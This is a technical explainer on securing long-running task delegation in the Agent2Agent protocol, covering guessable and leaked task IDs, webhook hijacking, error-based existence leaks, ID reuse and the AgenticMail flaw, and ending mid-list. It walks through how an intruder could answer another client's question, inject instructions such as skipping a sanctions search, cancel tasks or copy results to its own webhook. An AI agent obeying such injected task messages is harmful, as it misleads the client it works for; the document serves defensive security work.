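# Task Hijacking and Webhook Abuse in Long-Running Agent2Agent Delegation

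## How A2A handles work that outlasts a connection

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one AI agent hand work to another over the web and collect the result. The agents may come from different companies, and neither needs to see the other's tools, memory or plans. Google announced the protocol on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, on 23 June 2025 (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and a patch release, 1.0.1, followed in May. In August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation also hosts. AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and lists supply chains and financial services among the fields where A2A runs in production.

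A server normally answers a web request over the connection that carried it, so it doesn't need to work out who should get the answer. When a task takes two days, the connection closes and the client may restart several times, so the two sides need another way to match the result to the client. A2A uses a string that identifies the task and, if the client wants one, a web address to which the server reports. Task hijacking, which means reading, steering, stopping or redirecting a task without the right to do so, usually begins with the identifier, while webhook abuse begins with the address.

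### Roles, objects and an example

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two roles. The A2A client is the agent or application that delegates the work and receives the result, and the A2A server is the remote agent that accepts and carries out the work. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent (the client) asks a vetting agent operated by an outside firm (the server) whether a foundry, Halden Metals, is solvent, properly registered and free of sanctions. The job takes two days and pauses once partway through because the vetting agent needs more information.

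The purchasing agent first fetches the vetting agent's Agent Card, a public file that gives the server's address, its skills, the kinds of credentials it accepts and whether it can send notifications. Then it sends a message. A message is one turn of communication in either direction, and its parts can hold text, files, links or structured data. The vetting agent could answer a trivial request with a message of its own. For work worth tracking, it instead creates a task, which is a record with a state, a history of messages and a set of outputs called artifacts, which will include the vetting report. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, summarizes what a client sees of the other agent as a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through.

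The Task ID identifies the task in every later request about it. The server generates this string, and a careless server can generate it badly. The Context ID groups several tasks and messages into one conversation. If the manufacturer later also wants a check on Halden's parent company, the purchasing agent can open a new task under the same Context ID, and the vetting agent can draw on what it found the first time. According to *Life of a Task*, a page of the official documentation, a server built on a language model uses the Context ID to manage the model's context. A Context ID can therefore give access to material from earlier tasks.

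### The states of a task

A task carries one of nine state values. Eight of them describe real situations, and the ninth, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder.

| State | Kind | In the supplier check |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | The vetting agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | Active | It is searching registers and accounts |
| Input required | Interrupted | It has found two companies named Halden Metals and asks which one to vet |
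| Auth required | Interrupted | It would need approval to buy a credit report (this does not happen here) |
| Completed | Terminal | The report is ready |
| Failed | Terminal | An error ended the check |
| Canceled | Terminal | The manufacturer called the check off |
| Rejected | Terminal | The vetting agent declined the job |

A task in the input-required state waits for a message with its Task ID, and the server treats the next such message it accepts as the answer. Anyone other than the purchasing agent who can send that message can choose which Halden Metals the report describes.

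In the auth-required state, the credential has to reach the server over a separate channel unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. The server may then resume the task without another message from the client, so a client with no open connection can miss that the task has resumed.

A task can't be restarted once it reaches a terminal state. The server answers any further message to it with an error, and a correction or follow-up needs a new task, normally in the same context. *Life of a Task* lists traceability among the benefits of this rule, since every output can be traced to one piece of work. GetTask still returns a finished task and its artifacts until the server deletes them, and the specification sets no retention period, so Halden's report may stay readable under its Task ID long after the job ends.

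### Sending the request

On Monday morning the purchasing agent calls SendMessage. The requests below omit the outer envelope, some routine fields and the header carrying the client's credentials.

```
SendMessage
{ "message": {
    "parts": [{ "text": "Vet Halden Metals as a supplier of castings." }] },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true } }
```

The server replies with a new task:

```
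{ "task": { "id": "task-b91e",
            "contextId": "ctx-20d4",
            "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED" } } }
```

By default, the server holds its reply to SendMessage until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state, which here would keep the connection open for more than a day. A client can opt out with the `returnImmediately` setting. Ghumare identifies this default as the most likely cause when calls to an agent time out at a gateway. The specification is not entirely consistent about the default. Its description of SendMessage requires an immediate return, its description of `returnImmediately` requires the server to wait unless the client opts out, and its webhook example shows an immediate reply to a client that did not opt out. A client with long-running work is therefore better off setting `returnImmediately` explicitly.

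From here on the purchasing agent can manage the task with the ID alone. Three operations have it as their one required field:

```
GetTask          { "id": "task-b91e" }
SubscribeToTask  { "id": "task-b91e" }
CancelTask       { "id": "task-b91e" }
```

GetTask returns the task's current state, its artifacts and, if the client requests it, its history. SubscribeToTask opens a stream of live updates. CancelTask asks the server to stop the task, with no guarantee that it can. The body of these requests doesn't show whose task it is. The caller's identity is sent separately, typically as an access token in a header, and the server has to compare it with the task owner, the authenticated identity it recorded as the task's creator. A server that recorded no owner can't make this comparison.

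Version 1.0 also has ListTasks, which returns the tasks that the caller may see. Ghumare (2026) points out in the second part of *A2A v1.0* that before ListTasks existed, a client that lost its task IDs also lost the work. All these operations come in three forms, called bindings (JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP with JSON), which must behave alike. For example, GetTask in the HTTP binding is a GET request to `/tasks/{id}`. Documentation from 2025 uses older names for several of the operations, such as `message/send`, `tasks/get` and `tasks/resubscribe`.

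### Polling, streaming or push notifications

The purchasing agent now has to find out when the vetting agent needs something and when it has finished. The simplest way is polling, in which the client calls GetTask repeatedly. This works even if the client is behind a firewall that blocks inbound traffic, but it is wasteful for slow work. At one call every five minutes, the purchasing agent would make 576 calls in two days to learn of two events, the question and the result. Polling less often would reduce the number of calls but increase the delay before the purchasing agent sees the question.

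With streaming, the client keeps one connection open and the server sends each update as it happens. If the connection breaks, the client can rejoin through SubscribeToTask. It first receives the task's current state, but it may have missed status messages while disconnected. Several clients can subscribe to the same task, for example so that colleagues can watch it on different dashboards. The server must send the same events to all of them, but A2A defines no event for notifying existing subscribers that another has joined.

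Holding a connection open for two days is difficult, however, because a restart on either side breaks it. In the HTTP binding, the stream also closes when a task reaches an interrupted state, so the purchasing agent would lose its stream just when the vetting agent has a question. Ghumare calls streaming the easy path but the wrong one for any task that is still running when a developer deploys a new version of the program.

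With push notifications, the client doesn't have to keep a connection open. It gives the server a webhook, a web address where it accepts HTTP POST requests, and the server sends a request there when the task changes. The 2025 documentation page *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* recommends this for tasks that last minutes, hours or days, and for clients such as mobile apps that cannot stay connected. The purchasing agent can shut down on Monday and restart when the request arrives on Tuesday.

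Long tasks therefore favour push notifications, but these introduce new risks. With polling and streaming, the client opens every connection. With a webhook, the server sends requests to an address that someone else chose, and the client has to accept outside requests and decide which are genuine. The server must attempt delivery at least once but may stop after repeated failures, so a careful client still polls occasionally with GetTask.

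### The push notification config and the request it produces

The purchasing agent registers its webhook right after it receives the Task ID:

```
CreateTaskPushNotificationConfig
{ "taskId": "task-b91e",
  "url": "https://buyer.example/hooks/vetting",
  "token": "string-for-this-task",
  "authentication": { "scheme": "Bearer",
                      "credentials": "secret-for-this-task" } }
```

The server stores this as a push notification config. Three of its fields matter most here:

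- `url` is the address that the server will call. Of the three, only this one is mandatory.
- `token` is an optional string unique to the task or session. The 2025 documentation has the server send it back in a header of its own, so that the client can match the notification to the task. The request format in version 1.0 shows no place for it.
- `authentication` is optional too. It names a standard HTTP scheme, such as Bearer, and usually holds the credentials to send with it.

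These credentials authenticate the server to the client, the reverse of the usual direction. The client gives the server a secret, and the server sends it back with each notification to prove where the notification came from.

A client can also attach the config to its first SendMessage, so the webhook is active from the start. One task can have several configs, and the server must attempt delivery to all of them, so adding a webhook does not stop delivery to the earlier ones. Each config stays in force until the task completes or someone deletes it. Clients can also fetch, list and delete configs.

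On Tuesday the vetting agent finds the two companies with the same name, moves the task to input-required and sends this request:

```
POST /hooks/vetting HTTP/1.1
Host: buyer.example
Authorization: Bearer secret-for-this-task
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{ "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-b91e",
    "contextId": "ctx-20d4",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED" } } }
```

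The body always holds exactly one of four things: a whole task, a message, a status update or an artifact update. Streams carry the same four, but a notification travels as plain HTTP with JSON whichever binding the two agents otherwise use. The webhook confirms receipt with a success code. The purchasing agent then calls GetTask, finds the question and answers it with a second SendMessage, this time with the Task ID inside:

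```
SendMessage
{ "message": {
    "taskId": "task-b91e",
    "parts": [{ "text": "The foundry, not the trading company." }] },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true } }
```

The task returns to the working state. When a final notification on Wednesday shows that it has completed, the purchasing agent fetches the report with GetTask. If the manufacturer had lost interest on Tuesday, the purchasing agent would have sent a CancelTask request instead of the answer.

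### Possible attackers, and the force of MUST and SHOULD

Four kinds of attacker could interfere with the supplier check or misuse the machinery behind it.

- An outsider has no credentials for the vetting agent, but may have come across a Task ID in a log file and tries it out.
- Another authenticated client of the same server has valid credentials of its own. A competitor of the manufacturer might buy checks from the same vetting firm and use its own login on the Halden task.
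- A malicious client attacks through a task that it legitimately owns. It registers a webhook address that points into the vetting firm's internal network, or at an uninvolved third party, and the server sends the request on its behalf. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF).
- Anyone who learns the webhook address can post a false notification to it, for instance that Halden's check is complete, without ever contacting the vetting agent.

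*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the version 1.0 specification, assumes an adversary who is fully authenticated and follows every rule. This adversary may act as a client, a server, or an intermediary that accepts tasks from one agent and delegates them to the next. A dishonest vetting agent doesn't need to hijack the Halden task because it already holds the task, but an intermediary can matter a good deal once agents pass work along.

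The specification labels its protections against each attacker MUST or SHOULD, terms that internet standards usually take from RFC 2119. MUST means an absolute requirement, and SHOULD means a recommendation that an implementer may set aside with good reason. Servers MUST authenticate every request and check the caller's rights to the task, although each server defines those rights. The client MUST verify notifications with the credentials it supplied. Servers SHOULD check a webhook address before calling it, so a server that has good reason to skip this check can still conform.

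Lotfi and colleagues object that A2A makes critical security controls only recommended (SHOULD) or optional (MAY). This criticism fits the rules on webhook addresses well but fits those on task access less well. The task access rules are strictly worded, but each server defines its clients' rights and can define them wrongly.

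## Task identifiers: guessing, leakage and reuse

A Task ID can serve as a name or as a capability. If it is a name, like an invoice number, the server still has to check who is calling and whether that caller has any right to the task. If it is a capability, it gives access to anyone who has it, like the "anyone with the link" address of a shared document. The server then has to guard each ID like a password, whereas logging an ID that is only a name does little harm.

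In A2A, a Task ID identifies a task but doesn't grant access to it. The server must check every caller's rights, so an attacker who knows only the ID should not be able to access the task. If developers forget this check on CancelTask, they accidentally make the ID a capability, and any logged-in user who has it can cancel the task.

Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025) expects AI agents to make capabilities popular again, because an attacker can trick a language model into misusing broad permissions, while a handle to a single resource limits the damage. But such a handle has to stay secret, and A2A does nothing to keep Task IDs secret.

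### Who chooses the ID

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the server to generate a unique Task ID for each new task, and a client can't propose one. If a client includes a Task ID in a message, the ID must refer to an existing task. Otherwise, the server must return a TaskNotFoundError.

The specification doesn't require task IDs to be hard to guess, so a server that numbers its tasks 1, 2, 3 conforms. The description of the ID field gives a UUID (universally unique identifier, a standard 128-bit value) only as an example, and Google Cloud's *Task* reference page repeats that wording. The Context ID doesn't serve as a second secret, because a client may leave it out and the server must then infer it from the task.

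In the first 2025 version of A2A, the client chose the task ID. Google's original documentation, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes a single method, `tasks/send`, that could start a new task, resume an interrupted one or reopen a completed one. Because the client sent an ID in every case, the server could tell a new task from an existing one only by looking up the ID.

Suppose two clients of the vetting agent both number their tasks from 1. When the second client sends its first request, task 1 already exists on the server. If the server looks up tasks by ID alone, it adds the message to the first client's task and may return that client's results. If it instead stores a new record under the same ID, it overwrites the first client's work.

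An attacker could also cause a collision on purpose by predicting the manufacturer's next ID and creating that task first. The manufacturer's confidential request would then arrive in a task the attacker already controlled. These cases follow from the design, not from any reported incident, and Google's documentation doesn't discuss them. Its examples use UUIDs, which make accidental collisions very unlikely, but the server couldn't ensure that every client generated them properly. The server could have protected itself by storing each task under both the client's identity and the task ID.

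By May 2025, version 0.2.1 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* had made the server responsible for creating task IDs. The official Python library followed on 21 July with release 0.2.16, which began rejecting requests that name a nonexistent task. In *fix*, a proposal to change the library's code, njbrake (2025) had pointed out that a client making such a request could miss the task's push notifications. The change was meant to improve reliability, but it also stops a client from claiming an ID in advance.

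### How hard an ID is to guess

Suppose an ID contains b random bits, so that 2^b different IDs are possible, and n of them belong to live tasks. A single random guess hits a live task with probability n/2^b. After g guesses the expected number of hits is g·n/2^b, and while that number is small it is also very nearly the chance of at least one hit:

```
chance of a hit ≈ g · n / 2^b
```

A random (version 4) UUID has 122 random bits, because the format fixes the other six. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a year, far more than an ordinary server could answer, would make about 3.2 × 10^16 guesses. If the server had a million live tasks, the chance of guessing at least one task's UUID would be about 6 in 10^15 (3.2 × 10^16 guesses × 10^6 tasks ÷ 2^122, where 2^122 is about 5.3 × 10^36).

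Suppose IDs are 32 bits long, 1,000 tasks are live and an attacker makes 100 guesses a second, which a single laptop can manage. One guess in 4.3 million hits a task, so the attacker needs about 12 hours on average. The approximation breaks down here, because the expected number of hits after 12 hours is one but the chance of at least one hit is about 63%. If the vetting agent really issued IDs like `task-b91e`, with four random hexadecimal digits, an attacker could try all 65,536 of them in 11 minutes.

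Short random IDs also fail to meet the specification's one firm requirement, uniqueness. Once a server has created about 77,000 tasks with random 32-bit IDs, there is about a 50% chance that at least two share an ID. Collisions become likely this early because the number of pairs of tasks grows much faster than the number of tasks (the birthday problem).

Rate limits slow guessing, and the specification recommends them (SHOULD) for all operations. Limiting the attacker to one guess a second instead of 100 extends the 12 hours to 50 days. But if the limit applies per account, an attacker with 50 accounts needs only one day. Longer IDs are a more efficient defence, since every extra random bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the server's. Guessing is also easy to notice, because honest clients seldom ask for tasks that never existed.

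### Counters, timestamps and weak generators

The formula counts only the bits that an attacker can't predict, and a counter has none. A client that creates a task and receives number 1041 can infer that task 1040 probably belongs to someone else. If it creates another task a week later, it can also work out how many tasks the server accepted in between.

Some UUIDs look random but are largely predictable:

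| Scheme | What an attacker with one ID from the same server still has to guess |
|---|---|
| Counter | Almost nothing, since neighbouring numbers are likely to be valid |
| UUID version 1 | The time of creation, in steps of 100 nanoseconds |
| UUID version 7 | The millisecond of creation and up to 74 random bits |
| UUID version 4, weak generator | Very little, after collecting enough IDs |
| UUID version 4, secure generator | 122 random bits |

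A version 1 UUID combines the time with a value for the machine and a short sequence number. The last two rarely change, so a malicious client can copy them from the ID of one of its own tasks. If it knows the second in which the manufacturer's task began, ten million candidates remain, and at 100 guesses a second it can try them all in about 28 hours. It can narrow down the time by creating small tasks at regular intervals and reading the timestamps in their IDs.

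A version 7 UUID is much harder to guess if all 74 bits are random, but the standard allows an implementation to use some of them for a counter. The ID also reveals when the task began.

Even version 4 UUIDs are only as unpredictable as the random number generator behind them. VerSprite, in *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs) Are Yours Secure?*, warns that someone who holds earlier UUIDs from a system may be able to predict later ones. With enough outputs from a weak generator, an observer can reconstruct the internal state that produces them. *Cracking Phobos UUID*, an analysis of the D programming language's standard library, reports that an attacker who has collected 156 UUIDs needs at most 8,192 requests to hit the next one. On an A2A server with such a generator, any client could collect the UUIDs by creating 156 trivial tasks. The 8,192 guesses would then take 82 seconds at the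 rate used above.

A server therefore needs a cryptographically secure ID generator, and ordinary software tests can't confirm that it has one. For example, the tests that didier-durand submitted to the official Python library check that its UUID generator returns strings and that the IDs are unique, but unique IDs can still be predictable.

*RFC 9562*, the UUID standard (Davis, Peabody and Leach), presents uniqueness as the purpose of a UUID. It warns implementers not to assume that UUIDs are hard to guess and rules out using them as security capabilities. An A2A server is in line with this if it checks every caller and uses UUIDs only as names, but not if it relies on them to keep strangers out, however good its generator is. Random IDs are still useful as a second line of defence because they make a missing permission check much harder to exploit.

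### How an unguessable ID leaks

An attacker who can't guess an ID may still come across it, because A2A puts Task IDs in many places:

- In the HTTP binding the ID is part of the URL, as in `/tasks/task-b91e:cancel`, and web servers and proxies commonly write URLs to their access logs. The other two bindings carry the ID in the request body, which access logs usually omit.
- Every status update and artifact update sent to a webhook contains the Task ID. The webhook may not belong to the client alone. Google's original documentation expected large companies to run a central notification service that passes updates on to message queues or even email inboxes, and each of these then holds a copy of the ID.
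- A message can list the IDs of earlier tasks in a field called `referenceTaskIds`, to give the server more context. If the purchasing agent later hires a credit insurer's agent and cites the Halden task in its message, the insurer learns the vetting firm's Task ID.
- Error replies can repeat the ID. The specification's examples place it in the structured details of an error, and one also includes it in the readable message. The caller already knows the ID, but error messages tend to end up in monitoring tools and support tickets.
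- Links to output files can contain a task label. In one of the specification's examples, the address of a processed image has `task-bbb` in its path, so forwarding the link forwards the label too.

Logging Task IDs does not violate the specification, which bars sensitive information such as credentials and personal data from logs unless it is necessary and properly protected. A Task ID only names a task, so it is neither a credential nor personal data. Engineers also need Task IDs in their logs to trace failed jobs.

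A leaked Task ID is a serious problem on a server that relies on the ID as a secret, because A2A has no operation for changing it. Unlike an access token, which a company can revoke and replace, a leaked Task ID stays valid until the server deletes the task.

### Error replies that confirm a guess

A server can also leak information through the way it refuses a request. Suppose it answers "forbidden" (HTTP status 403) when a task belongs to another client and "not found" (404) when no such task exists. The manufacturer's competitor still can't read the Halden task, but it can confirm that the task exists. If the server numbers its tasks, an attacker can find every task it holds by trying each number. If it uses random UUIDs, an attacker with an old log file can still check which of the logged IDs are live, then try each operation on those.

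Under Section 3.3.2 of the specification, servers MUST NOT reveal the existence of resources that the client has no right to access. They MUST return a not-found error both when a resource doesn't exist and when the client isn't authorized to access it, and they SHOULD NOT distinguish between the two cases.

Yet the same section gives an attempt to access another user's task as an example of an authorization error, and 403 as an example code for such errors. A developer who follows these examples creates the leak that the rule forbids. It is safer to return 404 for every task the caller may not see and to keep 403 for refusals that reveal nothing about a particular task, such as when a caller's token doesn't permit cancellation at all. The error lists for the individual operations support this reading, since they define TaskNotFoundError as covering both nonexistent and inaccessible tasks.

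Using the same status code doesn't prevent leaks if the server checks a task's state before its owner. CancelTask returns TaskNotCancelableError for a task that has already ended, so a stranger who receives this error learns that the task exists and is over. A new message to a finished task can leak the same fact through UnsupportedOperationError.

Response times can differ as well, if the server loads the whole task before rejecting the caller. The specification therefore requires servers to check authorization before running any database query that could reveal whether a task exists. A server can meet the aim of this rule by searching for the task ID and the permitted owner in a single query, which returns an empty result whether the task is missing or belongs to someone else.

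This makes errors vaguer for honest clients. TaskNotFoundError can mean that the ID was never valid, that the task has expired or that the server has purged it. If the purchasing agent receives this error on Wednesday, the error doesn't indicate whether the vetting agent has deleted the Halden task or no longer recognizes the manufacturer as the task's owner.

### Reuse after purging or a restart

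When a server purges an old task, it normally also deletes the record of who owned it, but the Task ID remains in the client's database and in the logs on both sides. If the server later assigns the same ID to a new task, those old references point to someone else's work.

This can happen without an attacker. For example, the vetting agent might keep its task counter in memory and number the Halden check task 17. It restarts on Monday night, counts from 1 again and assigns 17 to the manufacturer's competitor on Tuesday morning. The purchasing agent then calls GetTask for task 17. If the server compares the caller with the new owner, it returns "not found". If it doesn't, the manufacturer receives the competitor's report, or its own answer about the foundry goes into the competitor's task.

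Old webhooks can make the mix-up worse. A task that disappears in a crash never completes, so its push notification config may stay in force. If the server keeps tasks in memory but configs in a database, the new task 17 may inherit the manufacturer's webhook, which would send the manufacturer updates about the competitor's task. The specification requires a client to check that each notification refers to a task it expects, but that check would pass because the purchasing agent is still waiting for news of task 17.

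Random IDs prevent most of these accidents. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, also keeps its A2A tasks in memory but gives each one a UUID. After a restart, the tasks are lost and an old ID matches nothing, so the client gets an error instead of another client's data. IDs can still repeat if an operator starts two copies of a server from the same saved machine state and the ID generator doesn't draw fresh randomness.

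*RFC 9416* (Gont and Arce, 2023), which covers the security of numeric identifiers in internet protocols, gives uniqueness during a specified period as a typical requirement. A2A specifies no period, so its rule, read strictly, forbids a server from ever using an ID twice. A server that has purged its old tasks can't compare a new ID with them, but it doesn't need to if each ID has 122 random bits. A server that uses a counter has to save the counter's value so that it doesn't repeat IDs after a restart.

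Under the first 2025 design, an attacker could have deliberately reused a task's ID by waiting until the server purged the task and then creating a new one with it. If the original client later requested its result, a server that didn't check ownership would have returned whatever the attacker's task contained. Version 1.0 prevents this by not letting clients choose IDs.

### The AgenticMail flaw

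AgenticMail is software that gives AI agents email addresses and phone numbers. It isn't an A2A product, but its agents also assign tasks to one another and refer to them by ID. Its developers treated the IDs as capabilities, so any agent that knew a task's ID could act on the task. *CVE-2026-57494 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how another part of the software leaked those IDs in versions of the `@agenticmail/api` package before 0.9.64.

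The attacker needs only an ordinary agent's key for the system. PT Security's *PT-2026-53183* (2026) sets out the attack in detail:

1. The attacker requests the account directory, which lists the names of the agents for any authenticated caller.
2. It asks for pending tasks and gives another agent's name as the assignee. The server doesn't compare this name with the caller's identity. It returns the other agent's pending and claimed tasks, including their IDs and contents.
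3. The attacker sends one of these IDs to the operations that claim a task, submit a result, or mark the task as completed or failed. None of these operations checks whether the caller has anything to do with the task, so the server carries out the request.

Yaohui Wang, who found the flaw, confirmed it in a local test with two agents, Alice and Bob, and one task assigned to Bob. Alice logged in with its own key, requested Bob's pending tasks and received the task's ID and secret contents. Alice then marked the task as completed and submitted a result, which the server stored as the task's result. If the task had been the supplier check, a competitor could have written the report on Halden Metals.

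GitLab's *GHSA-hjwc-26pj-v3pm* (2026) dates the advisory to 18 June, and NVD published its entry on 20 July. GitHub rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 (high severity). This probably understates the problem, because the rating includes a serious loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity, even though Alice replaced the result of Bob's task in the test.

Longer or more random IDs would have made no difference, since the server returned them on request. The report on PT Security's page recommends that AgenticMail restrict the task list to the agent concerned, administrators and agents with explicit permission, and that every operation on a task check the caller's relationship to it. The report adds that if the developers want to keep IDs as capabilities, the list should at least stop exposing them to unrelated agents. Fixing only the list would protect less, because any agent could still complete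 a task whose ID leaked through a log or an error message.

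## Who may read, resume, cancel or redirect a task

AgenticMail's server identified every caller correctly and still let one agent finish another's task. Authentication establishes who is calling but does not determine what that caller may do, which is the role of authorization. The manufacturer's competitor passes authentication at the vetting firm with its own login, so the firm can keep it away from the Halden task only by comparing the caller with the task's owner.

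A server still needs to make this comparison when a login has broad permissions. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, for example, requires a caller of CancelTask to hold one of two OAuth scopes, which are labels on an access token that specify the kinds of request it permits. Neither scope identifies a particular task, so a server that relied on scopes alone would let every customer with the right kind of token cancel every task. Google may run further checks.

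### What an intruder gains from each operation

The table applies when the competitor has its own valid login and has found the Halden Task ID in a leaked log, and the server checks only the login.

| Operation | What the competitor gains | What the manufacturer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| GetTask | The task's state, the vetting agent's question, the message history and any finished report | Nothing |
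| ListTasks | The tasks of every customer, without knowing any ID | Nothing |
| SendMessage or SendStreamingMessage, with the Task ID | Control over the work, and a copy of the task in the reply | An unfamiliar message in the history |
| SubscribeToTask | A live copy of every update | Nothing |
| CancelTask | An end to the check | A canceled task |
| CreateTaskPushNotificationConfig | A copy of every later update, sent to its own address | An extra entry in the list of webhooks |
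| GetTaskPushNotificationConfig, with the config's ID | The manufacturer's webhook address and perhaps its secret | Nothing |
| ListTaskPushNotificationConfigs | The same for every webhook on the task, with the config IDs | Nothing |
| DeleteTaskPushNotificationConfig, with the config's ID | Silence at the manufacturer's webhook | Missing notifications |

Operations that change a task also reveal its contents. By default, SendMessage returns the task and all its artifacts, so the competitor can send a message and receive the report. CancelTask also returns the task. SendMessage can register a webhook too, so a developer who guards GetTask and the webhook operations but forgets SendMessage leaves both the task's contents and webhook registration exposed.

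Cancellation does the most visible damage. The manufacturer has to start a new check and may lose two days. The task record has no standard field for who requested the cancellation, so the purchasing agent may conclude that the vetting firm dropped the job.

Even reading a push notification config can be risky, because the record can contain the secret that the vetting agent sends with each notification. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the server to return the webhook address and the notification settings, but doesn't specify whether to mask the secret. If the server returns the stored record unchanged, the competitor has everything it needs to send the manufacturer a false notification.

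An intruder can also run up costs for another user. *CVE-2026-65699* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in AgentGPT, a program for running AI agents. A logged-in user who obtained the ID of another user's run could attach tasks to it. This corrupted the run's history, used up its limited number of steps and charged the victim for the language model's use. INCIBE lists a severity of only 2.3 out of 10, but the harm would be greater on an A2A server whose agents buy data or place orders.

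### Answering a question meant for another client

On Tuesday the vetting agent asks whether to vet the foundry or the trading company. If the server checks only logins, the competitor can answer:

1. It calls GetTask with the leaked ID and reads the question.
2. It sends a message with the same Task ID, saying that the manufacturer means the trading company. It doesn't need the Context ID.
3. The server finds a task in the input-required state, accepts the message as the answer and returns the task to the working state.

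The purchasing agent has meanwhile received its notification. It calls GetTask to read the question, but the task is already working again. If its program reacts only to tasks that are waiting for input, it does nothing. If it sends its answer anyway, the server may accept it, since the specification allows further messages to any task that hasn't ended. The vetting agent then has two contradictory instructions, and it is hard to predict how a language model will handle them.

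On Wednesday the manufacturer receives a favourable report on the trading company and signs a contract with a foundry that nobody has vetted. Authenticating the notification wouldn't help, because it is genuine and carries the right secret, and the vetting agent did write the report. A careful reader might notice the wrong registration number, but an automated purchasing process may check only the verdict.

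The competitor can send any text, not only an answer to the question. It could ask the vetting agent to skip the sanctions search, and the agent would have no reason to treat this differently from the manufacturer's own instructions. An A2A message has an ID and a role, which is either "user" or "agent", but no field that identifies the sender, so in the task's history the competitor's message looks like one from the manufacturer. The purchasing agent can still detect the intrusion if it keeps the IDs of the messages it has sent and compares them with the history, provided the server returns the full history.

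The competitor has to answer before the purchasing agent does. An automated client may reply within seconds, but if the question needs a person's decision and arrives on a Friday evening, the task may wait all weekend.

### Copying results to a second webhook

A competitor that only wants the information can add a webhook without interfering with the task. It calls CreateTaskPushNotificationConfig with the Halden Task ID, its own address and credentials it chooses. The server stores this config alongside the manufacturer's and then sends every update to both addresses.

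What the competitor learns depends on what the server puts in its notifications. An artifact update contains the output, so the competitor would receive the full report. A bare status update shows only that the vetting agent has a question or has finished, although the timing alone can be valuable to a rival. If the competitor also deleted the manufacturer's config, it would redirect the updates instead of copying them, but the manufacturer would probably notice that they had stopped.

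For a two-day task, a webhook is more useful to an intruder than a subscription is, for the same reasons that it is more useful to the client. The specification doesn't tie a webhook config's lifetime to the login that created it, so if the vetting firm discovers the intrusion and closes the competitor's account, it also has to find and delete the webhook.

To prevent this attack, the server has to check whether the caller may receive this task's results. Checking the webhook's address isn't enough, because address checks stop a server from calling into private networks, and the competitor's webhook is at an ordinary public address.

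The purchasing agent can check for unfamiliar webhooks itself by calling ListTaskPushNotificationConfigs, which must return every active config for a task. Calling it once after registration and again before sending sensitive material would reveal the competitor's address. These calls are worth making for confidential work, though an intruder can still add a webhook just after the last one.

### What section 13.1 requires

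Section 13.1 of the specification requires servers to prevent all of these attacks. Servers MUST check authorization on every request and MUST limit results to what the caller may access, even if the request contains no filter. They MUST check authorization before any database query or other operation that could reveal the existence of a task the caller may not access.

Section 13.1 then sets rules for specific operations. ListTasks must return only tasks visible to the caller, and GetTask, cancellation, subscription and the webhook operations must verify access to the requested task. The list omits SendMessage, although it gives an intruder the most control. The rule about every request still covers SendMessage, and the description of SendMessage includes an error for tasks the caller can't access. But a developer who uses the list as a checklist could leave SendMessage without an access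 check.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects AI agents to tools and data, shows why A2A's rule matters. MCP's extension for long-running tasks has operations much like A2A's, but Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) reports that the text published on 28 July 2026 contains no requirement to check who is asking about a task. The design proposal behind the extension did contain one. An MCP server can therefore give one user's results to another and still conform to the extension, while an A2A server that did so would break A2A's rule.

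MCP's conformance tests had left that requirement out because a tester who doesn't know the login system can't tell from the messages whether a server checks permissions. Mindgard considers this reasonable. But an operator knows the login system and can test its own server with two accounts by creating a task with one and trying every operation on it with the other. Every attempt should return "not found", and ListTasks should omit the task.

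Developers can't assume their library performs authorization checks. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) describes per-user task authorization as new in version 1.1.0 of the official Java library, and A2A Project's *A2A Server* documentation labels it optional.

### An owner check for every operation

A server can satisfy section 13.1 with a short procedure:

```
every request:
  caller = the account named by the verified credentials
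  if there is none: return an authentication error (401)
  if this account may never use this operation: return 403

new task:
  store the new random id, owner = caller and the task in one write

request that names a task:
  find the record with this id AND owner = caller
  if there is none: return TaskNotFoundError
  only then check the task's state and carry out the request

list:
  select the records with owner = caller
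  apply the filters, count, sort, then cut into pages
```

The server has to take the caller's identity from the credentials, because a caller can write anything in a request field. It should also record a stable account identifier as the task's owner. An access token usually expires long before a two-day task ends, so if the server recorded the token itself as the owner, the purchasing agent would lose access to its own task once the token expired.

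If the server stores the owner in the same write as the task, no task is created without one. kabir (2026), in *feat!: add TaskAuthorizationProvider SPI for per-user task authorization*, proposed code for the official Java library that recorded the owner in a separate step after creating the task. A reviewer, ehsavoie, pointed out that two simultaneous requests could both find no owner on record. ehsavoie considered this safe in practice as long as recording an owner twice has no further effect, but every developer who writes such a check has to know about that condition. Tasks that predate the check also have no owner, and the server should refuse access to them until an administrator assigns one.

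Looking up a task by ID and owner together makes the ownership check hard to forget. If a developer writes one function that loads a task by ID and another that checks its owner, some operation will sooner or later call only the first. In *turul-a2a 0.1.6*, a community Rust library, the storage function that marks a task for cancellation requires the tenant, Task ID and owner as arguments, so code that omits the owner doesn't compile. Background processes, which have no caller, use separate functions that, according to the documentation, must not be used to handle requests.

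The combined search also returns the same error for missing and forbidden tasks. It resolves an apparent contradiction in section 13.1, which calls for the check before the query even though the server must query its database to find a task's owner.

Three details are easy to miss:

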